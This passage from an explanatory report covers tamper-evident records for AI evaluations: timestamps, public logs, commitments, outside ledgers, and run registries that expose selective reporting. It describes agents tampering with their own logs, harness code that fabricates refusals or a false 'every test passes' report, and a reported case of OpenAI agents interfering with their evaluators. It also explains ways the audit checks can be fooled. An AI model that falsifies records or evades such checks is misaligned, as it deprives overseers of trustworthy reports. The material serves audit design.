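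The servers cannot fake a date, because the reader checks the proof against the blockchain. At worst they can disappear, which is a problem if the proof is still incomplete. For the first few hours, it only points to the servers for the missing part. An evaluator who archives the incomplete proof and forgets about it may find ten years later that nobody can complete it. Running the software's upgrade command a day after creating the proof stores the full version with the record.

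Todd estimates that a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That can show that a record is older than a lawsuit, but not that the evaluator sealed it within a minute of the run. The reader has to trust the hash functions and assume that no group controls most of the network's computing power. OpenTimestamps is still in use. A talk at the free-software conference SFSCON (2025) presented it as a standard method with dozens of companies among its users.

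### Public logs

A public log lists everything that people have submitted, so readers can search for records as well as check one they already have. An AI safety institute, for example, could run a log in which evaluators enter the digest of every test, but it might then come under pressure to remove an embarrassing entry. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log that would expose the removal. The operator adds each entry that clients submit to a hash tree and publishes a new signed root. Auditors collect the roots and demand proofs from the operator.

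An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. Auditors also need a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. For example, suppose a log with two entries, A and B, has the root AB. After entries C and D are added, the root is H(AB, CD). The operator sends the auditor one digest, CD, and the auditor hashes it with the old root, AB, and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered A before computing the new root, that root would depend on a different digest for the first pair, and the operator could not find a substitute for CD that produced a match without a hash collision.

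The proof is longer when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the tree. In an example by Crosby and Wallach, the proof for a log that grows from three entries to seven contains five digests. But the proofs stay short even for very large logs. Proving that one entry is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a plain hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype. The prototype could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, notes that Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree.

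These protections work only if somebody asks for the proofs. An operator who knows that no one will check an entry can change it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that clients immediately pass each root they receive to the auditors.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of the log. It can show Heron-2's evaluator a version in which entry 5,000 is the failed test, and show everyone else a version in which entry 5,000 is an unrelated record. Each version has its own signed roots and valid proofs, so neither looks faulty on its own. Readers of the two versions can detect the fraud by comparing roots. If they hold different roots for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures prove that it lied to one of them. If one version is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the operator can't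 produce.

Auditors can share the roots with each other, or the operator can publish them where everyone sees the same value, such as a fixed spot in a newspaper. OpenTimestamps alone would not be enough, because the operator could timestamp the roots of both versions.

### Entries missing from the end

An agent on a long test may take over the machine that writes its log. Schneier and Kelsey worked out how much of such a log can survive in that case. Their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, also has a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their scheme, each entry has a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. After writing an entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the first key and can compute all the others.

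If the agent takes over after entry 200, it finds only the key for entry 201. To forge an earlier entry, it would have to reverse the hash function to recover that entry's key. It can write anything from entry 201 onward, and Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can prevent this.

The agent can also delete entries. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes a truncation attack, in which an attacker who wants to hide the break-in deletes the last entries before it, and the rest still passes as a valid, shorter log. The trusted machine can't detect this from the log alone because it has no record of how many entries there should be. Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to merge the signatures of all entries into one and erase the separate ones, so the attacker has no valid signature for a shorter log.

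This attack has limits, though. If the agent deletes entries 191 to 200, it can't add a new entry 191, because the machine has erased the key for that entry. Schneier and Kelsey's log also ends with a special closing entry, which the agent can't forge for the same reason. The agent can therefore make it look as if the machine crashed after entry 190, but not as if the test was completed. A reader should be suspicious of any log that lacks a closing entry.

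Schneier and Kelsey had in mind devices such as smart cards, which seldom had a connection to a trusted machine. With a constant connection, they wrote, the device could send each entry to the trusted machine as it was written. A test harness can usually do this even when the agent has no internet access. If the entries are too large, the harness can send only the latest digest once a minute. The agent could then remove at most a minute of history without leaving a mismatch.

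### Combining anchors

| Anchor | Who could backdate a record | Precision of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's signature | The evaluator, or a thief with its key | No independent date |
| Timestamping authority | The authority, or a thief with its key | Typically a second |
| Newspaper | Someone who could replace the printed copies | A day or a week |
| Bitcoin blockchain | Someone with most of the network's computing power | A few hours |
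| Public log | The operator, if readers don't compare roots | The time between published roots |

For most evaluations, a sensible choice is to sign the manifest, get tokens from two timestamping authorities and submit the digest to OpenTimestamps. This takes seconds. The tokens give an exact time, and the blockchain proof remains valid even if both authorities lose their keys.

Old timestamps need to be renewed before their hash function or signature method fails. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping the old certificate again with a newer method. A year later, with Bayer, they corrected this proposal to require that the new stamp cover both the record and the certificate. The old certificate contains only a digest of the record made with the old hash function. If someone learned to find collisions for that function, a forged record could match the certificate, and a new stamp on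 the certificate alone would not reveal the switch.

### No later than

A timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. The record may be much older, and it may be false. Suppose Heron-2's test ends on Monday at 16:00 with 471 refusals. On Thursday, the evaluator changes four scores and gets a genuine timestamp with Thursday's date. A reader who compares it with the end time in the settings file sees a gap of three days in which someone could have edited the record. But the evaluator can hide that gap by changing the end time in the file to two minutes before the timestamp.

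Haber and Stornetta wrote that a timestamp is evidence only against backdating. They considered it clearly useful for proving who had an idea first, and added that it can also protect records that nobody has a reason to falsify until long afterwards. If a company stamps all its documents every day, then by the time a lawsuit shows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. This protection works poorly for a failed safety test, because the motive to change the result arises as soon as the total appears. It works better for logs of an AI agent's everyday work, because nobody knows at the time which conversation will matter if an accident happens later.

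Todd notes that timestamps are also useful after a break-in. If a company knows which night an intruder broke into its servers, any record with an earlier timestamp is safe from that intruder, and auditors can concentrate on the rest.

### No earlier than

Bayer and colleagues also gave a rule for showing that someone made a document after a certain moment. The document must include something that nobody could have predicted before then. Kidnappers do this when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper. A file can include the output of a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals and keeps the old ones available. The digest of the latest Bitcoin block also works.

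If the Heron-2 record contains the beacon's value from 14:00 and has a timestamp from 16:05, someone finished the record between those times, assuming nobody knew the value early. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on one beacon can hash the values of two together, so that a cheat would have to know both in advance.

The lower bound covers different parts of the record depending on where the value goes. If the value is only in the settings file, the evaluator could have pasted it into a record from last year, such as the run in which the more cautious Heron-1 refused 483 times. The harness can instead use the value to choose 500 questions from a pool of 5,000. Nobody could then have known the selection before 14:00, but an evaluator with old answers to all 5,000 questions could still assemble a record from them. The harness could also put the value in every prompt and ask the model to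 repeat it. Old answers would lack the value, but somebody could add it with a short program.

The two bounds therefore narrow down when someone wrote the file, but they don't show how. Two hours is enough time to change four scores or have another model write 500 believable refusals.

Haber and Stornetta suggested making the timestamp part of the event itself, which leaves less time to alter a record before it is timestamped. Their example was a telephone exchange that can't connect a call without linking data from the previous one. A harness could similarly get a timestamp for each answer and its score before sending the next question. The evaluator could then no longer wait for the total, see that Heron-2 was four short and change four scores. It would have to falsify scores during the run, without knowing how many it needed.

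### Commitments

An evaluator can also publish a digest first and the content later, which is called a commitment. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as the jumbled letters "ceiiinosssttuv", which he later rearranged into the Latin for "as the extension, so the force". His method was not very secure, because the same letters might spell a different claim and a patient rival might have solved the puzzle. A good commitment is binding, so the author can't reveal different content later, and hiding, so nobody can read the content early.

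Before testing Heron-2, the evaluator could commit to a file containing the 500 questions, the grading rule and the 95% threshold. When the evaluator reveals the file after the test, anyone can check that it didn't lower the threshold to 94%, provided it made only one such commitment.

The hash function's collision resistance makes the commitment binding, but a digest alone doesn't hide short content. If the evaluator commits to Heron-2's result by hashing only the text "94.2", a laptop that computes a million digests a second can hash all 1,001 possible scores from 0.0 to 100.0 in about a thousandth of a second.

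The solution is a salt, a long random value that the evaluator hashes together with the score and keeps secret until it reveals both. A 128-bit salt leaves about 3.4 × 10^41 combinations of salt and score to try. A random four-digit number would be too short, because it leaves only ten million combinations, which the same laptop could try in ten seconds.

Salts can go wrong in other ways:

- If the evaluator uses the same salt for ten models, revealing one score also reveals the salt, and readers can guess the other nine scores.
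- If the evaluator loses the salt, it can't prove what it committed to.
- If the software joins the score and the salt without a separator, a score of 9 with the salt "42ab" gives the same text as a score of 94 with the salt "2ab". The evaluator could then reveal either score. Separate named fields prevent this.

### Hashed benchmark answers

Some tests have answers that their authors never want to reveal. If a public test of what a model knows about biological weapons included the correct answers, terrorists could use them. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. A developer could hash its model's answers and count how many match the published hashes.

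Several experts each write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends every question to the other experts, who answer it and return only hashes. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered or whose hashes don't match, and publishes the rest. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without seeing their answers.

Hashing allows only exact matches, so a question has to have one short, unambiguous answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. Short answers are easy to guess, and a secret salt can't help because developers need to compute the hashes themselves. Bricman uses the question as the salt. This forces an attacker to start over on each question but doesn't stop them from trying every likely answer.

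To slow such guessing, Bricman uses a hash function that is deliberately slow to compute. With the settings he suggests, one hash takes about a minute on one processor core. Hashing a list of 100,000 chemical names would take 69 days on one core, but less than two hours on 1,000 cores. The hash also slows honest users, who would need over eight hours on one core to hash 500 answers. An attacker can also ask a language model for the likeliest answers and try those first. Bricman saw this risk in 2023, and it has grown as models have improved. He also acknowledged that a developer could lie about its model's score.

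First Proof, a 2026 set of research problems in mathematics, avoided the guessing problem by publishing its answers in encrypted form, but this works only for answers that the authors are willing to release later. Wattamwar and colleagues plan to let their evaluation software verify expected answers that developers can't read, and they will have to decide who holds the salt. If the salt is public, anyone can score a model or guess the answers. If it stays on a server that limits the number of attempts, guessing becomes impractical, but developers have to trust the server's operator to score them honestly.

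## Whether a sealed record was true when it was written

A seal exposes changes made to a record after sealing, even by the person who wrote it, but it does not stop that person from sealing a false record. Suppose Heron-2's harness contains a few extra lines of code that replace every fifth harmful answer with a refusal and save it with a score of 1. Heron-2 gives 29 harmful answers, so the code replaces five of them. The record then shows 476 refusals, or 95.2%, which is a pass. The harness seals each entry immediately and gets a timestamp for it. Nobody changes the files afterwards, so every digest matches, and the scores add up.

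Checking these files more closely doesn't help, for a reason Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If two histories leave identical files, but a claim about the run is true in one and false in the other, any rule based only on those files must give the same verdict for both. That verdict is wrong for one of them unless it is "undecidable". Zhao applies the argument to actions missing from an agent's log, but it also applies to the five false refusals, because an honest test of a model that refused 476 times could have left the same files.

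Honest staff do not guarantee a true record either, because the AI agents being evaluated can interfere with the evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents interfered with the automated systems that evaluated them, although Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that this did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

### Sixteen frameworks, one writer each

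Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen frameworks with public source code for running AI coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep a log that the software only adds to, while the other thirteen have no such log. In all three, the software writes the log itself. One of the three also has a checksum, but the same software computes it.

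A language model did the audit. It read each framework's code three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and the majority verdict counted. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. It gave partial credit on the sixteenth, but people who re-judged that verdict blind agreed with the first model. Two people also re-judged a sample of verdicts on other properties. They agreed with the first model on 26 of 33, just under the 80% that the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers drew no conclusions about those properties. The finding that no framework keeps such a record is probably right, because an outside program that writes one would be easy to spot and two models from different companies found none. The finding doesn't cover closed-source products such as Claude Code.

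*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple JSON log, which a malicious tool can overwrite. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

*Auditable Agents* also grades records from 0, for no protection, to 3, for digital signatures. Dai and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4. A harness that seals only its own record stays at level 1 on their scale, because level 2 requires a second writer. Fourteen of the sixteen frameworks are at level 0 and two are at level 1. A developer could reach level 3 on the *Auditable Agents* scale and still have no protection against the five false refusals.

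### A valid chain over false entries

To test a seal on records falsified as they were saved, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and changed the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, the function left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a fabricated closing paragraph in which the model seemed to report that it had rerun all the tests and that "every test passes". The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

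This was bound to happen, because a chain hashes whatever the harness puts in it. The 28 runs therefore don't measure how common false records are, but they do show that changing a single function in real software is enough to produce one, without breaking any cryptography.

Records can also mislead when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects them all and prompts it to send just one. The saved record omits both the rejected calls and the rejection. When the unmodified harness was run with GPT-5.5, the records from 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls. In all, 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing. The model had sent 21 of them together with other calls, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers could not explain the last two.

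How often this happens depends on the model. By a slightly stricter count, SWE-agent's records were misleading on 15 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. Across five harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

The rejected calls should matter to a safety evaluator, though perhaps not to a programmer who only wants working code. None of them ran, but they show what the agent tried to do. For example, an agent may have tried to delete a database and failed only because it sent two calls at once.

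### What readers notice

A seal can't show that a record is false, but a careful reader might. Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short coding tasks, twice each, and gave the 140 records to three language models, along with two files per run that the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly named the fault that the agent had to fix in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none exceeded 17%, which suggests that the records are informative.

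The researchers then took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each. They removed an entry, added one for an event that never happened, or rewrote one, for example turning a failed test into a passed one. Their first attempts left clues such as duplicate identifiers. They revised the script that made the changes over five rounds, until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The three models then judged one version at a time. Twenty people did the same, with three people judging each version and the majority deciding.

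| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

These rates would be of little use to an auditor. If ten of 100 records were altered, Claude would flag about five of the altered records and about five clean ones. Gemini would flag eight or nine of the altered records but also about 38 clean ones, so roughly four in five of its flags would be wrong.

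Careless forgeries would be easier to spot than these, and newer models may well do better. But even a more capable reader can't detect the removal of an entry if it left no trace. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether the false aider records were faithful. Claude classified 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek classified 8 of the 14 as unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records.

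Claude did better on the invented paragraph, which described a test run with no matching test output in the record. It flagged the paragraph all 14 times. But when the researchers had asked only what happened in the run, Claude quoted the same paragraph as the agent's own report, also all 14 times. An auditor who suspects a record should therefore ask about the suspicion directly, not just request a summary.

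The models also overrated their evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and mark whether each was corroborated, meaning it rested on something other than the agent's own words. A program then located each passage and checked who had written it. Claude marked 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but by the program's check 69% were, a gap of 18 percentage points. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek, and 96% and 41% for Gemini. Before a later set of runs with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap would be at least 10 points, and it was 30.

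Even the program's standard is lenient, because it counts tool output that the harness saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, all of it from the two extra files. Those files show the fault and the resulting code. For everything in between, the reader had only the harness's own record, a kind of record that Dai and colleagues call hearsay.

### The outside ledger

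A harness can leave anything it likes out of its own record, but it still has to call the model and act on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed an outside ledger at these two points. It is a second account of the run, written by a process that the harness does not control, and it works like this:

1. At the model boundary, a proxy passes messages between the harness and the model, and logs every request and every reply.
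2. At the environment boundary, a monitor logs every program that starts and every file that changes. It also logs exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, where 0 means success.
3. Both write to a database that accepts new rows but refuses changes to old ones. The rows form hash chains, and a public timestamping service stamps the latest row.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units, each of which is one piece of model text, one tool call or one tool output.
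5. The program looks for each of the ledger's units in the record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
6. It then does the reverse check, looking for each of the record's units in the ledger. A unit with no counterpart there is a fabrication or a rewrite.

For SWE-agent, the ledger contains the rejected reply but the record doesn't, so step 5 finds the omission. For aider, the ledger contains the model's last reply and nothing after it, so step 6 finds the invented paragraph. In the Heron-2 case, the ledger would contain the five harmful answers that the harness replaced.

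The ledger and the comparison take about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. They also need a short list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add, such as error messages. The proxy delays each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger needs 1.08 times as much data as the record, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because it kept every intermediate save.

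It matters that a program makes the comparison. When the researchers gave the three models the ledger along with the record, the models identified the fault no more often than they did with the record alone.

### How well the comparison works

On the 28 false aider records, the two checks reported every omission and every fabrication. That was an easy test, since the researchers knew in advance what was false. An auditor has to judge one unfamiliar record at a time, and three further tests come closer to that:

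| Records | Alterations reported | Clean records that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Three harnesses, runs by GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same model and rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 37 false alarms in the first test are the fairer figure. Most occurred because a harness never sends the last tool output of a run back to the model, so that output is missing from the model side of the ledger. The researchers had exempted such gaps in one record format before the test, and extended the exemption to two more formats after reading the records. An auditor using the original list of exemptions would have wrongly flagged about a third of the honest records.

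For the second test, the researchers therefore fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The reverse check then flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions correctly reported SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of them. Rules that flag nothing might be too loose, so the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged all 199.

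They also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and had it try to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the reverse check tests only whether a sentence occurs in the ledger, not how many times. A stricter version, which limits how often a record can reuse a ledger entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

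Repetition would be a serious problem in a refusal test, where a model may give the same short refusal hundreds of times. Heron-2's harness could copy a refusal over each of the five harmful answers, and the original reverse check would accept all five. The search for omissions would still show that the harmful answers were missing, so an evaluator needs to run the comparison in both directions.

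### False results that reach the model

A harness can also put the same falsehood into both accounts by sending it to the model. Dai and colleagues also built this case, using added code on 14 runs to intercept the output of any failed test and change it to a pass before either the model or the record received it. Tests failed on 11 of those runs. The model side of the ledger and the record then both contained the false result, so comparing them would have shown nothing wrong.

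The environment side had logged the test program's exit code, which still showed a failure. A check of exit codes found all 11 false results and flagged none of the 14 honest runs. Without that check, the ledger could make a reader less accurate. In the two runs where the agent had not fixed the fault, Claude correctly identified this from the record alone, but reported both faults as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but they show how a second account can make a false one more believable.

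An exit code shows only whether a program succeeded or failed. If a harness changes one number in the last tool output of a run, neither side of the ledger shows the change. The environment side would also add little to a question-and-answer test like Heron-2's, because no program's exit code depends on the model's answer.

The reverse check also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes. Heron-2's harness could tell the model to refuse everything, then leave that instruction out of the record. The proxy logs every request, so the instruction would be in the ledger, but an evaluator would have to compare the prompts as well to find it.

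### Trust in the operator

With the outside ledger, the reader has to trust the operator, who runs the proxy and the database, instead of the harness. In the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues made it hard for the harness to interfere by giving the two writers separate database accounts and blocking all of the harness's network connections except the one to the proxy. No other connection succeeded. These measures don't restrain the operator, who owns the database and can remove its protections. The ledger's hash chains and timestamps would expose a later change, but an operator could write a false ledger from the start and seal it.

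The ledger can be checked against the model provider's own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. Within 24 hours, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger's version byte for byte. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, but all 426 matched. An auditor should get such copies directly from the provider, which could also sign a receipt for each call.

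This works less well when a developer tests its own model, because the developer is both the operator and the provider, so both copies come from the party whose claim the reader wants to check. An outside evaluator would have to run the proxy on its own computers, and even then the ledger would cover only the traffic that passed through the proxy.

For agents in everyday use, a second writer often already exists. In Zhao's example, a company's agent sends emails through a mail gateway that a different team runs. The gateway keeps its own log of deliveries, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log in both directions. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each type of consequential action in every deployment, and routinely comparing the two accounts.

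The evidence for the outside ledger comes from a single study of five harnesses, with one operator and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that works for days, or a team of agents that exchange messages, would produce far more text that never crosses the model boundary in its original form. The list of exemptions would probably have to grow, and a harness built to deceive could hide something in any of them.

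### Less time to lie

Seals still leave a liar less time, at least when the liar is a person. Once the harness has timestamped each answer, an employee who dislikes the total or an intruder who breaks in later can no longer change an answer unnoticed. These are real threats, and an outside ledger alone would be a clumsy way to deal with them.

The reply assumes that someone outside holds the latest digest. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on agent harnesses, points out that if no one outside holds it, somebody could still change the last entry of the chain, which holds the final verdict.

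Code written in advance can change an answer in the interval before the harness seals the entry. The code that replaces every fifth harmful answer takes less than a millisecond and doesn't need the final score. SWE-agent discarded tool calls in the same interval, though no one meant to deceive. Sealing more often shortens that interval but can't remove it, because the harness has to write an entry before anyone can hash it.

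The ledger needs a seal as well, because an operator who learned of a mismatch could otherwise edit it to match the harness's record. An evaluator should therefore seal the two accounts separately as soon as the run ends, and publish both digests before anyone compares the accounts. Any later change to either account would then be detectable.

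## Whether a sealed record is complete

An outside ledger can show that the record of one run has no missing entries, such as the tool calls that SWE-agent dropped, but it can't show how many other runs there were. If an evaluator tests Heron-2 twenty times, keeps a ledger and a genuine timestamp for each run, and publishes only the best run's record, that record passes every check described so far. A record can also be openly incomplete, because the evaluator or the developer withholds certain files or paragraphs. A seal is useful for these withheld parts, but does little to reveal runs that nobody mentions.

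### The best of twenty runs

A model that gets 70% of a certain kind of question right should score about 350 on a set of 500 such questions, but some sets happen to suit it better than others. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.05 percentage points. The model will score 72% or more on about one set in six.

If the evaluator uses 20 independent sets, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. That is 70 + 1.87 × 2.05, or about 73.8%. The expected best score keeps rising with more runs, although the model stays the same:

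| Independent runs of 500 questions | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 72.4% |
| 20 | 73.8% |
| 100 | 75.1% |

Longer tests reduce the effect. With 5,000 questions in each set, the best of 20 would be about 71.2%.

If Heron-2's true refusal rate is 94.2%, it will reach the 475 refusals required to pass on about one in four fresh sets of 500 questions. An evaluator who tries ten sets therefore has about a 95% chance of getting at least one pass without altering any scores.

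The evaluator can seal all 20 records and show only one. The recipient can't use that record to find the other 19, because a timestamping authority doesn't name its customers and OpenTimestamps mixes everyone's digests together. A team will also end up publishing its luckiest result, without meaning to mislead anyone, if it looks for bugs in its harness after every disappointing run and stops looking after a good one.

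### Private variants on a public leaderboard

The website Chatbot Arena scores AI models using votes from people who type a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased variants there under code names and published the score of only one. The researchers collected about 5,800 of these contests between January and March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous models. They counted 27 variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including variants on the site's separate leaderboard for models that read images, Meta's total was 43.

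The researchers also tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary box in the paper still has an increase of about 100 points for ten variants.)

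LMArena, which operates the site, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. The paper now describes a simulation of individual votes instead.

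The two estimates differ largely because they measure different things. LMArena simulated identical submissions, so its 11 points come from luck alone. A rough calculation supports that figure. After 3,000 votes between equal models, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differ in quality, so part of their 50 points comes from the chosen variant being better. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but if only some developers use private testing, a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one that entered just once.

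LMArena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from such chance differences. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena works with the developers it ranks.

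Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first reply skipped the point he found most interesting, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only some of the scores. The site has since changed some of its rules. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, a policy from LMArena (2025) marked the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The policy also promised a public list of retired models and, from July 2025, all the vote data behind the leaderboard.

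The operator now calls itself Arena. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) goes further on one point. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score is "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. The policy offers only a fraction of the vote data. Developers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. An undated edition, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules on private variants.

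Fresh votes remove most of the luck from the published score, but readers still can't tell how many variants the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on retracting scores and a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, but the policy contains neither. Arena could at least publish the count. It gives every variant its own anonymous label, so it could print "one of 27 tested" next to a score without revealing anything about the other 26.

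### Ten proofs and an unknown number of failures

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade. The problems ranged from packing spheres in high dimensions to a question about lattices that bears on post-quantum cryptography. An internal version of the model Astra found the proofs and wrote each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can run the check, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the proofs.

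Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. (Willison took $2,000 as the cost per problem, but OpenAI's wording suggests that it was the total for all ten.) In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as confirming that the company tried other major problems without success, though Brown did not say how many.

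The missing number doesn't weaken any of the ten theorems, because failing on other problems can't make a valid proof invalid. But it does limit what people can conclude about the model, such as how often it succeeds and what a success costs. By contrast, the 19 unpublished runs show that the published score of 73.8% is too high.

One genuine record of an agent sabotaging a safety test proves that it can do so, however many harmless runs came before. But a record of an agent behaving well proves little about how it usually behaves unless the reader knows how many runs there were.

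*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, shows how different results look when the failures are included. Before testing any model, the researchers chose 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture with a budget of $300, and the researchers reported every result. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the researchers left it out of the score because it cost $405 at the model's true prices, which was over the budget.

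They then gave Astra further attempts under looser conditions and reported these separately. Across all attempts, it settled five conjectures. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. Someone who saw only the five proofs and their costs would greatly underestimate the total.

OpenAI did give the total number of problems attempted for a later, larger release. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model tried roughly 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results. If each group settles one problem, the success rate is about 9%. The Decoder reported a rate of 1% to 2% for an earlier database of AI attempts on Erdős problems. The models and problems differ too much for a direct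 comparison, but either rate is better evidence of reliability than a list of successes.

### Registering runs before they start

To make unpublished runs visible, somebody has to count them before anyone knows the results. For Heron-2, an outside registry could do this in four steps:

1. The evaluator registers a plan that fixes the model version, the way of choosing questions, the pass threshold, the number of runs and the treatment of crashes. The registry publishes the plan's digest with the date and the evaluator's name.
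2. Before each run, the registry issues the next number in a sequence.
3. When the run stops for any reason, the evaluator sends the registry the digest of its record.
4. The final report lists every number, with a score or an explanation for each.

A reader who finds runs 1, 2 and 4 in the report can then ask about run 3. An evaluator could also secretly commit to two thresholds, 95% and 94%, and later reveal only the one that suits the result. If the registry lists all plans under the evaluator's name, readers will see both plans.

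Unfinished runs have to count too. Heron-2 passes if it gives at most 25 helpful answers, so an evaluator who watches the scores could stop each run at the 26th and report a crash, leaving only passes among the finished runs. A sensible plan counts any run that stops after the model's first answer as a fail, and allows a replacement only when the fault came before the model did anything. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose that their count of Astra's further attempts leaves out those that technical failures cut short. The omission does no harm if the failures were random, but readers have to take that on trust.

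An evaluator might still rehearse in secret and register a run only after seeing a good score. If the registered run uses the same questions and the model answers almost the same way each time, the rehearsal predicts the result. To prevent this, the plan can use a randomness beacon to select the questions after registration. A lucky rehearsal then gives no advantage, because the registered run uses a new random selection of questions. The evaluator can still use rehearsals to find a variant that is really better, but the registered score will then be an unbiased estimate for that variant.

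### An error budget for audits

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of accounting to AI agents that do research. Its Discovery Certification Protocol, from September 2026, tests whether an agent's result depended on what it learned from its experiments. Suppose an agent runs a series of experiments and produces a program with a high score. The auditor gives fresh copies of the agent the same starting material and budget, but withholds the first agent's history and all new measurements. If even one copy reaches the same score, within a small tolerance, this counts as a recovery, and the claim that the result depended on the experiments fails.

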